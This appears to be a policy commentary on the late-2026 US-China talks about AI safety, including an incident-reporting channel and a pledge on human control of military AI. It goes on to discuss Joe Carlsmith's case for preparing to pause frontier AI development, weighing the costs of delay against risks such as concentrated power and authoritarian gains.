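The talks between the United States and China have not yet dealt with the pace of AI development. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Ahead of the next meeting, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

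Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

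A military AI promise of this kind would not slow research even if both sides kept it. The incident channel could be more useful for a later agreement, because a government that discovers a suspicious training run or a runaway agent needs someone to call. But the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who takes the calls.

Xi and Trump have both spoken in favour of some restraint. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for joint work on safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes what he calls globalist regulation of AI. A pause on frontier research would almost certainly be unacceptable to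 him on both grounds.

China also objected to the American rule of 16 November on renting advanced chips, although the dispute did not stop the talks. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

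### The case for restraint and its costs

Carlsmith argues for restraint mainly because learning to control powerful AI takes time, even if AI does most of the safety research. A government that rules out ever slowing down has no plan if survival requires more time. He therefore wants governments to develop the ability to stop, whether or not they use it now.

He tries to estimate what would be lost by stopping. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Suppose a safe superintelligence would eliminate both. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least a tenth of a percentage point, counting only humanity's survival, or by about one point, counting the lives of people alive today as well.

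The first years of a pause could easily pass this test if the danger is anywhere near the estimates Gan uses. If the total risk is only 1%, a year's delay would have to remove at least a tenth of that risk, and later years would be harder to justify. Carlsmith also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and finds that a delay of more than a few years would usually leave them worse off.

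Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A domestic regulator can approve AI models without building any, as an aviation authority does with aircraft. An international pause might instead bring all frontier development into a single project, or depend on one country with enough military power to force the others to comply, and either arrangement could remain in place after the danger that justified it had passed.

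Restraint can also help authoritarian states gain on democracies, and Carlsmith thinks that people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Democracies could lose their lead by regulating alone, or by sharing technical secrets as part of a deal. Other threats may grow during a pause, for example if existing AI makes it easier to create biological weapons. A badly designed pause could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

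If the United States slowed down alone for less than a year, it would not need an international inspection body and would probably still be ahead at the end, though by a smaller margin. A global pause of several decades would need strict, lasting controls across many countries, and Carlsmith doubts that these could stop secret work on AI methods for that long. He favours preparing for pauses of a few years, partly because he expects the first years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research.
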